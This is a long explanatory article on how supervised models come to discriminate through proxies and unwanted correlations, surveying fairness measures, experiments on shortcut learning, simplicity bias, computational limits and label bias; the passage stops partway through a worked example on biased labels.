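# Supervised learning against discrimination when designers do not know which correlations a model learns

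## How a model learns to discriminate from labelled examples

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program infers a rule from examples already labelled with answers. Lenders use it to estimate whether an applicant will repay, and employers use it to rank job applications. Designers collect past cases, label each with an outcome, and run an algorithm that finds patterns connecting the two. Some of those patterns may disadvantage people because of their race, sex or another characteristic that the designers never meant the system to use, and the designers may not know these patterns exist.

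The standard illustration is a recruiting system that Amazon began building in 2014. Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a Reuters report based on five unnamed sources, made it public. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, which learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' resumes. The resumes covered ten years, and most came from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down resumes that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two all-women's colleges. They also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' resumes.

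Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the particular terms it had found. According to Dastin's sources, the models could still have found other discriminatory ways of sorting candidates. For example, someone listing words that reveal an applicant's sex would immediately include "women's" but would probably never think of the verb "executed". Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Besides being biased, the models often recommended unqualified people, with results close to random. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

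### What training does

Each past case enters training as a pair. One half, x, holds the features: the facts about the person that the model receives as input, such as education, years of experience or the words on a resume. The other half, y, is the label, the answer on record for that case, for example 1 for "hired" and 0 for "not hired". Ordinary training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), searches for a function f that makes the average error over all n examples as small as possible:

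(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that measures how bad each mismatch between prediction and label is. Many models first produce a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how often people with these features have the label 1. The designers then choose a cut-off that turns the score into a decision. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, explains that if wrong acceptances and wrong rejections count equally, a cut-off of one half produces the fewest errors.

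The designers also have an intended rule, which is how they want the model to make decisions. In hiring it might be "prefer the people who will do the job well". This rule enters the formula above only through the labels, so training favors any feature that lowers the average error, whether or not the designers would approve of it. An unwanted correlation is a pattern that helps to predict the training labels but that the designers would reject if they saw the model using it. In discrimination cases, the pattern involves a protected attribute, a characteristic on which decisions should not depend. For employment, Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin.

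### Why deleting the protected column fails

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject the obvious remedy of removing the protected attribute from the data before training, because a model can usually predict the missing attribute from other features. They call this remedy "fairness through unawareness". A feature or combination of features that carries information about the protected attribute is a proxy.

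In an invented example of how much harm one proxy can do, an employer has records of 500 applicants from group A, of whom it hired 60%, and 500 from group B, of whom it hired 30%. Most of group A live in the north of the city and most of group B in the south. Within each group, district made no difference to the employer's past decisions.

| District | Group A | Group B | Hired overall |
|---|---|---|---|
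| North | 400 applicants, 240 hired | 100 applicants, 30 hired | 270 of 500 (54%) |
| South | 100 applicants, 60 hired | 400 applicants, 120 hired | 180 of 500 (36%) |

The employer deletes the group column and trains a model on district alone. The model predicts 54% for every applicant from the north and 36% for every applicant from the south. With a cut-off of 50%, it accepts everyone from the north and rejects everyone from the south, so it accepts 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap between the groups is 60 percentage points in the model's decisions, compared with 30 in the records.

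The model learns to use the district because it improves accuracy. A model with no features would do best by rejecting everyone, which would match 55% of the past decisions; with the district, it matches 59%. All of that gain comes from the link between district and group, since the district predicts nothing within either group. The cut-off then widens the gap between the groups. Their average scores differ by only about 11 points (50.4% for group A and 39.6% for group B), but the cut-off accepts everyone who scores 54% and rejects everyone who scores 36%. Deleting the group column did reduce the gap, because a model that had it would have accepted all of group A and none of group B.

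In real data sets, many features besides district can correlate with a protected attribute. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such feature is a weak predictor of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains a great many of them, and together they can identify it with high accuracy. When a model has enough of these features, deleting the protected column hardly changes its decisions, because the remaining columns together act as a substitute. Designers cannot always spot the substitute by reading the column names. Few people would have guessed, for example, that photographs of the retina predict a person's sex very accurately.

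### Direct and indirect discrimination

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. In direct discrimination, which US law calls disparate treatment, the decision-maker uses the protected attribute itself. In indirect discrimination, which roughly corresponds to disparate impact in US law, a rule that never mentions the attribute still puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. *Conscientious Classification* (D'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019) gives redlining as the classic example of indirect discrimination, because lenders refused people based on their postal code, which stood in for a protected attribute. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) treats discrimination by proxy as a particularly harmful subset of disparate impact.

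An auditor can easily check a model for direct discrimination by changing the protected attribute, keeping every other input fixed, and seeing whether the output changes. The district model passes because the protected attribute is not one of its inputs. For indirect discrimination, US practice often starts from the rule of thumb that the worse-off group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. The district model fails this test because it selects group B at a quarter of group A's rate. An employer whose model fails may still plead business necessity. UMass' *How to train models that do not propagate discrimination* mentions a strength requirement for firefighters, which may exclude more women than men and still be lawful.

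A case against a learned model can be hard to prove because, as Swisher points out in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, a disparity may arise from a hundred features acting together, and the claimant then cannot point to one that causes it. He describes the lawsuit of Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, who applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and got none. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, but his disparate-impact claims were still pending when Swisher's essay appeared.

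### Two measures of a gap

Researchers have turned these ideas into conditions that anyone can check against a table of decisions. Write Ŷ for the model's decision, Y for the recorded outcome and G for the group. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, compares only people who have the same recorded outcome:

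P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

The condition equalises the true positive rate (the share of people with a good outcome whom the model accepts) when y = 1, and the false positive rate when y = 0. The district model violates both conditions. It accepts 80% of group A and 20% of group B, both among people the employer hired in the past and among those the employer turned away.

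Each measure also allows some decisions that look unfair. An employer can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully from group A and at random from group B, as long as it hires the same percentage of each. Parity also rules out a perfectly accurate predictor whenever the rate of the true outcome differs between the groups, which is the main reason Hardt and colleagues wanted an alternative. Equalized odds always allows a perfect predictor, but the measure is therefore only as good as the recorded outcomes. In the example above, a model that reproduced every past hiring decision would satisfy equalized odds while hiring 60% of one group and 30% of the other.

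The same paper calls both conditions "oblivious" because they depend only on the group, the outcome and the decision, not on which features produced the decision. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations with different causes can yield identical statistics, so no test of this type can tell them apart, even when most people would call one fair and the other unfair.

### Proxy use inside a model

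In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) examine the intermediate steps of a model's calculation. They say that a model makes proxy use of a protected attribute if the result of some intermediate step is strongly associated with the attribute and has a causal influence on the final decision.

Their examples are four ways a bank might decide on home loans. A bank that reads the applicant's race uses it explicitly. A bank that refuses everyone from two mostly black postal codes uses a proxy. Another bank accepts one mostly white and one mostly black postal code and refuses one of each. It could have worked out race from the data, but its rule does not do so, and therefore does not meet the definition. The last bank hides what it does by using different criteria in different areas. In white areas it lends to people who show strong interest in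 a loan, and in black areas to people who show little, who are less likely to take up the offer. If half of each group shows strong interest, the acceptance rates are equal and demographic parity holds. The program still meets the definition, because it contains a step that sorts applicants by race and then treats them differently.

Since perfect proxies are rare, Datta and colleagues also give a graded version. They measure the association between an intermediate result X and a protected attribute Z as

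d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The value is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for two unrelated quantities. Influence is the probability that the decision changes when one person's value of X gives way to that of another person drawn at random. An analyst picks a threshold for each, and the model has proxy use if a single step reaches both. For the district model the influence is 0.5, which is large. The association comes to only about 0.16, even though knowing someone's district lets one guess the group correctly four times in five. An analyst who set the association threshold at 0.2 would clear a model that accepts one group at four times the rate of the other. The definition makes the question precise, but somebody still has to decide how strong a proxy must be before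 it counts.

Somebody also has to decide which proxies are acceptable. The paper leaves this to a "normative judgment oracle", in practice human experts who approve or reject each proxy use. Business necessity may excuse some uses. According to the paper, US law does not treat voluntary characteristics such as hair style as proxies, even when they correlate highly with race.

### Spurious and unwanted correlations

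Machine-learning researchers usually call bad patterns spurious correlations. In statistics, the term means an association that arises by coincidence or from a third factor, without a causal link. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, starts from that definition, but most researchers use the term more loosely. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examined 287 papers and found that only 12 relied on a causal notion. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that a correlation fails to generalise to new data. Papers also objected that a correlation was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), was socially or ethically harmful (80), or would not be used by a human (53).

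In the sense most useful for discussing discrimination, a spurious correlation is one that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. Bell and Wang describe a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Hospitals differed in where they put the token and in how common pneumonia was, so the token predicted pneumonia in the training data. The pattern would break in a new hospital that placed the token differently, and testing the model on X-rays from that hospital would reveal the failure.

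An unwanted correlation can persist in new data. If the city in the hiring example stays segregated and the employer keeps its habits, the district will predict next year's hiring decisions just as well as last year's. Testing the model on fresh applicants would then show stable accuracy and not reveal the problem. Using the district is wrong because people should not lose a job over where their group lives. That is a moral judgement, which the data do not contain and more data of the same kind will not supply. A strength test and a postal code might correlate equally with a protected attribute, but a fire service could defend using the test and not the postal code. Bell and Wang reach a similar conclusion about spuriousness in general, which they regard as mostly a reflection of what developers or users intend and expect. People have to make the moral judgement, and they can only judge patterns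 they know about or have described in some general way.

### What designers may not know

The designers of a model may be ignorant of four separate things, and they can know some of them without the others.

Designers may not know which attribute to check for discrimination. Statutes list protected attributes, but a model can disadvantage a group that no single listed attribute describes, such as women of one ethnic minority. A listed category may also be too coarse to reveal harm to some of its members. Swisher observes that learned models form their own classifications from hundreds or thousands of features, while the law measures harm only against its named categories.

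Designers who have identified a protected attribute may still not know which features act as proxies for it. Amazon's engineers knew that their model discriminated by sex, and they found a few of the terms that indicated sex. But 50,000 terms form about 1.25 billion pairs that might indicate it jointly, which is too many to review by hand, even without longer combinations.

Often nobody has recorded which group each person belongs to. Without these group labels, which are different from the labels the model learns to predict, an employer cannot calculate demographic parity or equalized odds. The owner of the district model would see only hiring rates of 54% and 36% in two parts of a city. Leaving out the protected attribute lowers the risk of direct discrimination but also makes discrimination harder to detect, which D'Alessandro and colleagues call a paradox for data scientists. All the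 methods in their survey for reducing discrimination require the attribute.

Finally, designers may not know whether the labels are sound. In the example, the employer hired group A at twice the rate of group B, but the records do not show whether the applicants differed in ability or the managers were prejudiced. Ordinary training treats both histories the same way. The label can also measure the wrong thing. Swisher cites a widely used health-care algorithm that took past spending as a stand-in for medical need and so assigned Black patients lower risk scores. Even perfect predictions of spending would not have corrected that error.

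## Why correct labels may not exclude a discriminatory rule

Even if every record's label correctly states what happened or what the right answer was, a model trained on the records may not learn the intended rule.

1. Labels constrain a model only on the examples that the designers supply.
2. Several rules can fit those examples, and some of them may be discriminatory.
3. To exclude an unwanted rule, the training data must include disambiguating data, which are labelled examples on which the intended rule and the unwanted one give different answers.
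4. To choose such examples, designers must know what the unwanted rule is.
5. Designers often do not know it.

Therefore designers cannot rely on labelled examples alone to keep a model from discriminating.

A model may happen to learn the intended rule, but the argument concludes that designers have no grounds to count on this. Premise 1 follows from how training works, since average error is calculated only from the supplied examples. Amazon's case illustrates premise 5, because its engineers found the word "women's" but had no list of the other terms that might have the same effect. The other three premises are more open to dispute.

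### How many rules fit the same labels

Suppose an employer records whether each applicant passed a skills test and whether they live in the north of the city. Every past applicant who passed happened to live in the north, and everyone who failed lived in the south. The employer correctly hired those who passed.

Four rules fit these records perfectly: hire people who passed, hire people from the north, hire people who meet both conditions, or hire people who meet at least one. The rules differ only on southerners who passed and northerners who failed, and the records contain neither. Examples on which the intended rule and an unwanted one agree are called ambiguous data. Adding a million more examples like those in the records would not eliminate any of the four rules. A single correct label for a southerner who passed would eliminate two, and one for a northerner who failed would then leave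 only the intended rule.

The number of rules that fit the records grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 kinds of applicant. If all ten features always agree in the records, the employer has seen only two of those kinds, and 2^1022 rules fit. Most of these rules are so odd that no learning algorithm would learn them. When several rules fit the data, which one the model learns depends only on the algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to select some rules over others.

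### An experiment in which every label was correct

Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, deliberately created ambiguous data. They further trained three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a dataset about everyday knowledge. The label was always the correct option, but each question also had "(Reward: 5)" next to the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" next to the others. A model could therefore fit every label either by answering the question or by picking the option with the higher number.

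To separate the two rules, Jia and Wu moved the high number to a randomly chosen wrong option. The models picked that option on 97–100% of 300 test questions, while models trained on the same questions without annotations picked it on 12–16%. When the researchers removed the annotations, the models still answered 72–78% of the questions correctly on average. They could do the task, but they followed the annotation when it was present. A designer would have missed this by testing the models only without annotations or with the high number on the correct option.

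Jia and Wu obtained the same result with annotations that did not suggest a reward, such as "Temperature" and the invented word "Florp". The effect also appeared in a set of runs where only about 61 of 6,000 training examples carried the annotation. In those runs, the Gemma model's accuracy was 48% when the annotation was on a wrong option, compared with 82% for a separate model that had seen no annotations.

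One variation tests the claim that only disambiguating data can exclude an unwanted rule. Jia and Wu included an instruction to ignore the annotation in every training example, but left the annotation on the correct option each time. The models still chose wrong options that carried the annotation on more than 99% of questions. The designers knew about the pattern and named it in the instruction, but this made no difference because no label ever contradicted the pattern.

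The experiment has limits as evidence about discrimination. The annotation was artificial and conspicuous, the models were small by current standards, and several of the variations rest on a single training run. In addition, a model trained only on general instructions, with no annotated questions, followed the misplaced annotation on 60% of questions. Jia and Wu therefore allow that training on annotated questions may partly have released an existing tendency that training on plain questions suppresses. Thousands of correct labels still failed to remove the tendency, whether it existed beforehand or was learned from the annotated questions.

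### One set of data from two different processes

Correct labels may not exclude a discriminatory rule even when the data are more varied. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the two candidate features disagree in almost a third of the data, but the labels still do not determine which one a model should use. The features X₁ and X₂ and the label Y each take the value 0 or 1, and both labels are equally common.

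| Features that match the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Both X₁ and X₂ | 0.6375 |
| X₁ only | 0.1125 |
| X₂ only | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.0375 |

Half the data come from each of two environments, meaning separate sources such as two hospitals or two branches of a firm. Nobody recorded which example came from which environment. Two quite different processes could have produced the table.

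In one process, X₁ influences the outcome directly, and Y equals X₁ 75% of the time in both environments. X₂ is a by-product of the outcome. It matches Y 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, or 85% on average. Once Y is fixed, the two features vary independently, so the shares are products:

0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375; 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125; 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125; 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375

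In the other process, X₂ influences the outcome, and Y equals X₂ 85% of the time in both environments. X₁ is now the by-product, matching Y 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, or 75% on average. The four products are unchanged because the same numbers are multiplied in the opposite order. Even infinitely many pooled examples would not show which process produced them.

Ordinary training would produce a model that follows X₂ wherever the features disagree, because that gives 85% accuracy instead of 75%. In a new environment where the by-product matches the outcome only 10% of the time, the model keeps its 85% accuracy if X₂ is the direct influence. If X₂ is the by-product, accuracy falls to 10%, while a rule based on X₁ would have kept 75%. A record of the environments would have identified the direct influence in advance, because only its match rate is the same in both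 environments.

Lin and colleagues generalise the example in their Theorem 1. Let X_v be the stable features, X_s the spurious ones, and P(X, Y) the distribution of the pooled data. Then there is always another division of the features, X′_v and X′_s, which counts at least one of the spurious features as stable and, with suitable random noise, generates exactly the same P(X, Y). For a single stable feature, the proof swaps the two roles. Any joint distribution can be written as

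P(X_s) × P(Y | X_s) × P(X_v | Y, X_s)

and this product can serve as a recipe for generating data: draw the spurious features, draw the label from them, then draw the stable feature from both. The recipe reproduces the data, and in it the spurious features are the direct cause of the label.

The theorem defines stable features as the direct causes of the label and assumes the learner sees only pooled pairs of inputs and labels. It places no restriction on what processes might exist, so the alternative it constructs may be far-fetched. A learner could still choose correctly if it started with well-founded assumptions about which processes are more likely. Lin and colleagues therefore conclude that learning stable features requires either extra information or an inductive bias that researchers state openly.

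Discrimination adds another difficulty, because a direct cause of the label may be a feature the designers don't want the model to use. If managers in every branch favour group A, group membership is a stable, direct cause of being hired, so even a method that found stable features perfectly would keep it.

### The digit tests

Lin and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits in two colours. In one data set, the digit's shape was the stable feature and its colour was spurious; in the other, the roles were reversed. Both training sets followed the proportions in the table above. In the test images, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

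| Method | Records of environments? | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the stable feature alone | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to find features on which one classifier is the best choice in every environment, so it requires known environments. When they are unknown, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) infers them from a first model's errors. Learning from failure (LfF) also uses a first model's errors.

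No method without environment records did well on both the test with stable shape and the test with stable colour. EIIL did slightly better than IRM when shape was stable, but it also relied on shape when colour was stable and scored 17.8%, far below the 50% that guessing would achieve. Its assumptions suited only the first data set. Ordinary training failed when shape was stable because it relied on colour, the more accurate predictor in both training sets. A researcher who ran only the test with stable shape might wrongly conclude that EIIL can discover the right feature unaided.

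### Counterexamples that nobody chose

The argument also claims that designers must know the unwanted rule to choose data against it, but they may not have to choose such data. Most real correlations are imperfect, so an ordinary sample already contains examples that contradict them. Some women write "executed" on their resumes and some men do not, and correct labels for these applicants count against using the word as a substitute for ability.

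Such counterexamples can be very effective. In another experiment, Jia and Wu kept every label correct but varied how often the annotation marked the correct option during training. They used Qwen3 and the ARC-Challenge set of exam questions, with three training runs per setting.

| Annotation correct in training | Accuracy without annotation | Follows annotation to a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
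| 50% of examples | 91.0% | 5.3% |
| 100% of examples | 86.0% | 94.6% |

The annotation in the first row was still informative, since it was right more often than a random guess among the options. But the many examples that contradicted it almost eliminated the model's reliance on it.

Counterexamples did less to prevent models from relying on the annotation when they were rarer. Using mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset, Jia and Wu varied how often the annotation was right between these extremes. The curves they fitted to the results were halfway up when it was right in about 86–94% of the training examples. Models could therefore come to depend strongly on a pattern even when one training example in ten contradicted it.

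*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) offers a formula for when counterexamples are too few, in a toy setting with two features. The core feature always agrees with the label and has strength β_c, meaning the size of the number that the model receives. The spurious feature has strength β_s and agrees with the label in a share α of the examples. A simple linear model favours the spurious feature when

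β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

The term 2α − 1 is the share of examples that support the spurious feature minus the share that contradict it. If the spurious feature is right 95% of the time, it dominates the learning once it is about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. If it is right 75% of the time, it must be more than twice as strong, and at 50% it cannot dominate at any strength. Very long training could still correct this particular model when the spurious feature dominates, because the core feature separates the two labels perfectly.

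*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in photographs of faces. The researchers trained models to recognise blond hair, which was correlated with sex in the training data. When the correlation was strong, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group for which the model does worst) of 76%. Removing the shared bias raised it to 89%.

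Designers can also supply useful information without naming the unwanted rule. ZIN, a method proposed by Lin and colleagues, takes an extra variable Z, such as the time or place each example was collected. It then searches for a way to divide the data by Z that reveals which features have an unstable link to the label. For this to work, Z must add no information about the label once the stable features are known, and each spurious feature's link to the label must differ between groups under at least one division by Z. Lin and colleagues prove that, under further technical assumptions, these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for the method to work.

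One test of ZIN involved recognising smiles in photographs, where the training data linked smiling to sex. Ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test setting. ZIN, given seven other attributes such as "young" and "eyeglasses" but not sex, reached 67.3%. With just one of the seven, it did no better than ordinary training. IRM, which received the sex of each person, reached 75.0%.

Designers can therefore exclude an unwanted rule without knowing what it is, if their data happen to contain enough counterexamples or if a variable exposes the pattern indirectly. But to rely on either, they need some reason to think that the counterexamples are numerous enough or that the variable is suitable. Accuracy on more data of the same kind is not such a reason. Dividing the data by place or time also does not help with a proxy whose link to the label is the same everywhere, such as district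 in a uniformly segregated country.

### Simplicity bias

Another reply is that, although many rules fit the data, models tend to learn the intended one. The best-studied candidate for such a tendency is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) surveys work that attributes much of the networks' success on new data to this bias. Memorising the training examples would require a very complicated function, so simplicity bias steers a network towards a general pattern instead. If the intended rule is simpler than the discriminatory one, the same bias would favour the intended rule.

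The discriminatory rule is often simpler than the intended one. Reading one word on a resume is easier than judging whether a career history suits a job. Jia and Wu mention simplicity bias as a possible explanation for their results, since copying a marked option may be easier to learn than answering questions. They leave this as a hypothesis and did not measure the complexity of either rule.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain why the bias can work in both directions. They treat learning as an attempt to write down the training labels in as few bits as possible. The learner first writes down a rule and then, for each of the N examples, whatever the rule leaves uncertain about the label:

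total length = (bits to describe the rule) + N × (average bits per label, given the rule)

A simple rule has a low fixed cost, and an accurate rule has a low cost per example. Which total is lowest depends on N. Some invented figures illustrate this:

| Rule | Bits to describe it | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unwanted cue | 100 | 0.6 |
| Intended rule | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| Intended rule combined with a complicated unwanted cue | 10,000 | 0.2 |

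With fewer than 3,000 examples, the simple cue gives the shortest total description. Between 3,000 and 90,000, the intended rule does. Beyond 90,000, the complicated cue does, because it saves enough on each label to offset its own long description. Simplicity bias therefore hurts in the smallest data sets, where it favours the simple cue, but helps in the middle range, where it keeps the learner from using the complicated one.

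Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In some tests, the digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. In others, the image contained watermarks that predicted the label well but required the network to memorise many patterns. The amounts of data at which the networks switched from one feature to another closely matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.976. In the watermark tests, reliance on the digit's shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data and then fell. The switches were more gradual than the theory implies. The theory also covers only rules that use entirely separate features, whereas real features overlap.

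The theory suggests that a larger set of resumes might stop a hiring model from relying on a single word that reveals a protected attribute, but also lead it to learn a subtle combination of hundreds of words that reveals the same attribute. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from large amounts of general data, alters how much data these changes require. Marty and colleagues note that pretraining makes complicated features easier to learn later. They are referring to the intended features, but the reasoning applies equally to complicated proxies.

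The training procedure also affects which rule a model learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, on handwritten digits with an added spurious pixel. Stochastic gradient descent, the classic optimiser, tends to learn the dominant feature first. This helped when the pixel was faint and the digit dominated. When the pixel was bright enough to dominate, Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features more evenly, gave better results. Choosing well between the two requires knowing how bright the pixel is. Designers who do not know that an unwanted pattern exists cannot tell how simple or strong it is compared with the intended rule, so they cannot tell whether their learner's bias will help or hinder learning the intended rule.

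### When the data hold the answer but no fast method finds it

Even designers who have recorded the environments may be unable to recover the right rule in a reasonable time. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Checking every combination of features is not efficient by this definition. There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 features out of 20, but about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 out of 1,000.

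Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied the simplest version of the search in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. They assumed two environments with the exact correlations known in each, so there is no sampling error. The task is to decide whether any set of features has the same best linear formula for predicting the outcome in both environments, excluding the formula that ignores every feature. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means an efficient algorithm that always solved it would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists. The problem remains hard even when the data identify the right set of features.

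Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 for a learner that works from samples. They start from a puzzle in which one hidden combination of a few features predicts the label, then add a spurious feature whose link to the label differs between environments. The correct answer is the hidden combination, which predicts equally well in every environment. An exhaustive search can find it from a number of examples that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Any efficient algorithm that came reasonably close to the answer would also solve the original puzzle.

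Zhou and colleagues' result depends on their assumption that the puzzle is hard. They motivate the assumption with existing results about related problems, but do not claim that it follows directly from them. In their construction, the difficulty is finding the good rule that should replace the spurious feature. The feature itself is easy to detect, because its correlation with the label visibly changes between environments.

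Both results concern the worst case, and a particular hiring or lending data set may be much easier. Zhou and colleagues list cases where faster methods work, such as when simple correlations that differ between environments reveal the spurious features, or when the spurious features are uncorrelated with the intended ones within each environment. Coloured digits roughly meet the first condition, which may explain why IRM did well on them. In small artificial problems designed to be difficult, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

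The environments must also differ enough. In one of the models that Zhou and colleagues analyse, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much the spurious features' link to the label varies between environments. Halving that variation quadruples the data required, and with no variation, no amount of data is enough to identify the right rule. They suggest that practitioners first check for this variation by calculating each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and looking for large differences. This check finds unstable patterns, but it would miss a discriminatory proxy that predicts the label equally well in every environment.

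## When the labels themselves discriminate

In Jia and Wu's experiments, every label was correct, and the models made errors because too few examples separated the intended rule from the unwanted one. Training data can also have label bias, which means that the recorded labels differ systematically, by group, from the labels the intended rule would give. This can happen because past decision-makers discriminated, or because the label measures a poor proxy for what the designers care about.

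*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives an example from criminal justice. A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but the records contain arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, the recorded reoffending rate is biased against that group, and a model trained on these records will probably learn to discriminate.

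When labels are biased, the examples that could have distinguished the intended rule from the discriminatory one often have discriminatory labels themselves. Collecting more of these examples only gives the model more evidence for the discriminatory rule.

### One set of records, several explanations

The employer in the earlier example hired 300 of 500 applicants from group A and 150 of 500 from group B. Suppose the managers never hired anyone unsuitable. At least three explanations fit the records exactly:

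| Explanation | Suitable in A | Suitable in B | Suitable people from B turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The groups differ and the labels are correct | 300 | 150 | 0 |
| The groups are alike and the labels are biased | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| Some of each | 300 | 200 | 50 |

Write s for the share of group B who are suitable and v for the share of those people whom the managers turned away. The records determine only the product:

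s × (1 − v) = 0.30

Any value of s from 0.30 to 1 is possible, with v = 1 − 0.30/s. Recording more features does not help, because it only gives each type of applicant a separate equation of this kind, with its own two unknowns.

The right model depends on which explanation is true. If the groups differ, a model that accepts 300 people from each group takes at least 150 unsuitable people from group B. If the groups are alike, a model that reproduces the records turns away 150 suitable people from group B. The employer could find out more by hiring some applicants at random and measuring how well they work, if that measure is not biased too. With only the existing records, the employer has to rely on an outside assumption.

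### Two opposed worldviews

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes two such assumptions. It distinguishes the construct space, which holds the qualities a decision ought to depend on, from the observed space, which holds what people can measure. For example, a college might want to admit applicants with perseverance but have only their answers to a survey about it. The designers care about the construct space, but a decision procedure can use only the observed space.

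The first worldview, "what you see is what you get", assumes that the construct space and the observed space can be matched so that the distance between any two people changes by at most a small amount ε. Two applicants with similar test scores and school grades are then similar in ability. The second worldview, "we're all equal", assumes that the groups have almost the same distribution of qualities in the construct space, so any large gap in the observed space must come from the way people were measured or treated. Friedler and colleagues mention research that found that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, functioned differently for African-American students. A college that accepts the second worldview would regard a gap in those scores as a fault of the test.

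Each worldview justifies a different kind of procedure. Under the first, a college can treat people fairly, meaning that people with similar qualities get similar decisions, by giving similar decisions to people with similar records. Even then, a yes-or-no decision must treat some nearly identical people differently because they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Under the second, a college can avoid discrimination by giving the groups similar decisions overall, as demographic parity requires. Friedler and colleagues prove a guarantee for each pairing of worldview and procedure. They also show that if the second worldview is false and the groups do differ, equalising their outcomes discriminates against the better-performing group, whose members receive worse decisions than less able people in the other group.

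Both worldviews can be wrong at once, as in the third row of the table, where group B has fewer suitable applicants and the managers also discriminated. "We're all equal" can also be a moral position rather than a factual claim. A college may believe that some applicants are less prepared because of the schools they attended, and decide that it should not penalize them for it. No measurement could refute that position, because it is about what the college ought to reward.

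### Corrections that assume how the bias arose

An assumption about how the labels became biased can justify a fairness condition, and it can also let a learner work out what the correct labels would have implied. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) assume that the best possible rule accepts the same share of both groups and has the same error rate, η, in each. In their model, the data for the advantaged group A are unbiased, but in group B, which makes up a share r of the population, each good outcome is recorded as bad with probability ν.

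An invented example has 800 people from group A and 200 from group B. Half of each group passed a test. Of those who passed, 90% would do well in the job, as would 10% of those who failed. Managers recorded half of the good workers in group B as bad.

| | Would do well | Recorded as good |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, 400 passed | 360 | 360 |
| Group A, 400 failed | 40 | 40 |
| Group B, 100 passed | 90 | 45 |
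| Group B, 100 failed | 10 | 5 |

If the model can use group membership, ordinary training produces a model that accepts the people from group A who passed and rejects everyone from group B. Because the recorded labels are biased, this rule contradicts fewer of them (130) than the better rule of accepting everyone who passed (140).

Blum and Stangl add the condition of equal opportunity, which requires the model to accept the same share of the people recorded as good in each group. This is the half of equalized odds that concerns good outcomes. Accepting everyone who passed meets the condition even on the biased records, because it accepts 360 of the 400 people recorded as good in group A and 45 of the 50 in group B, or 90% of each. The managers removed good labels from group B at random, which halved both of its numbers and left the ratio unchanged. Rejecting all of group B would now require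 rejecting all of group A too, which would disagree with 450 labels, so training finds the right rule instead.

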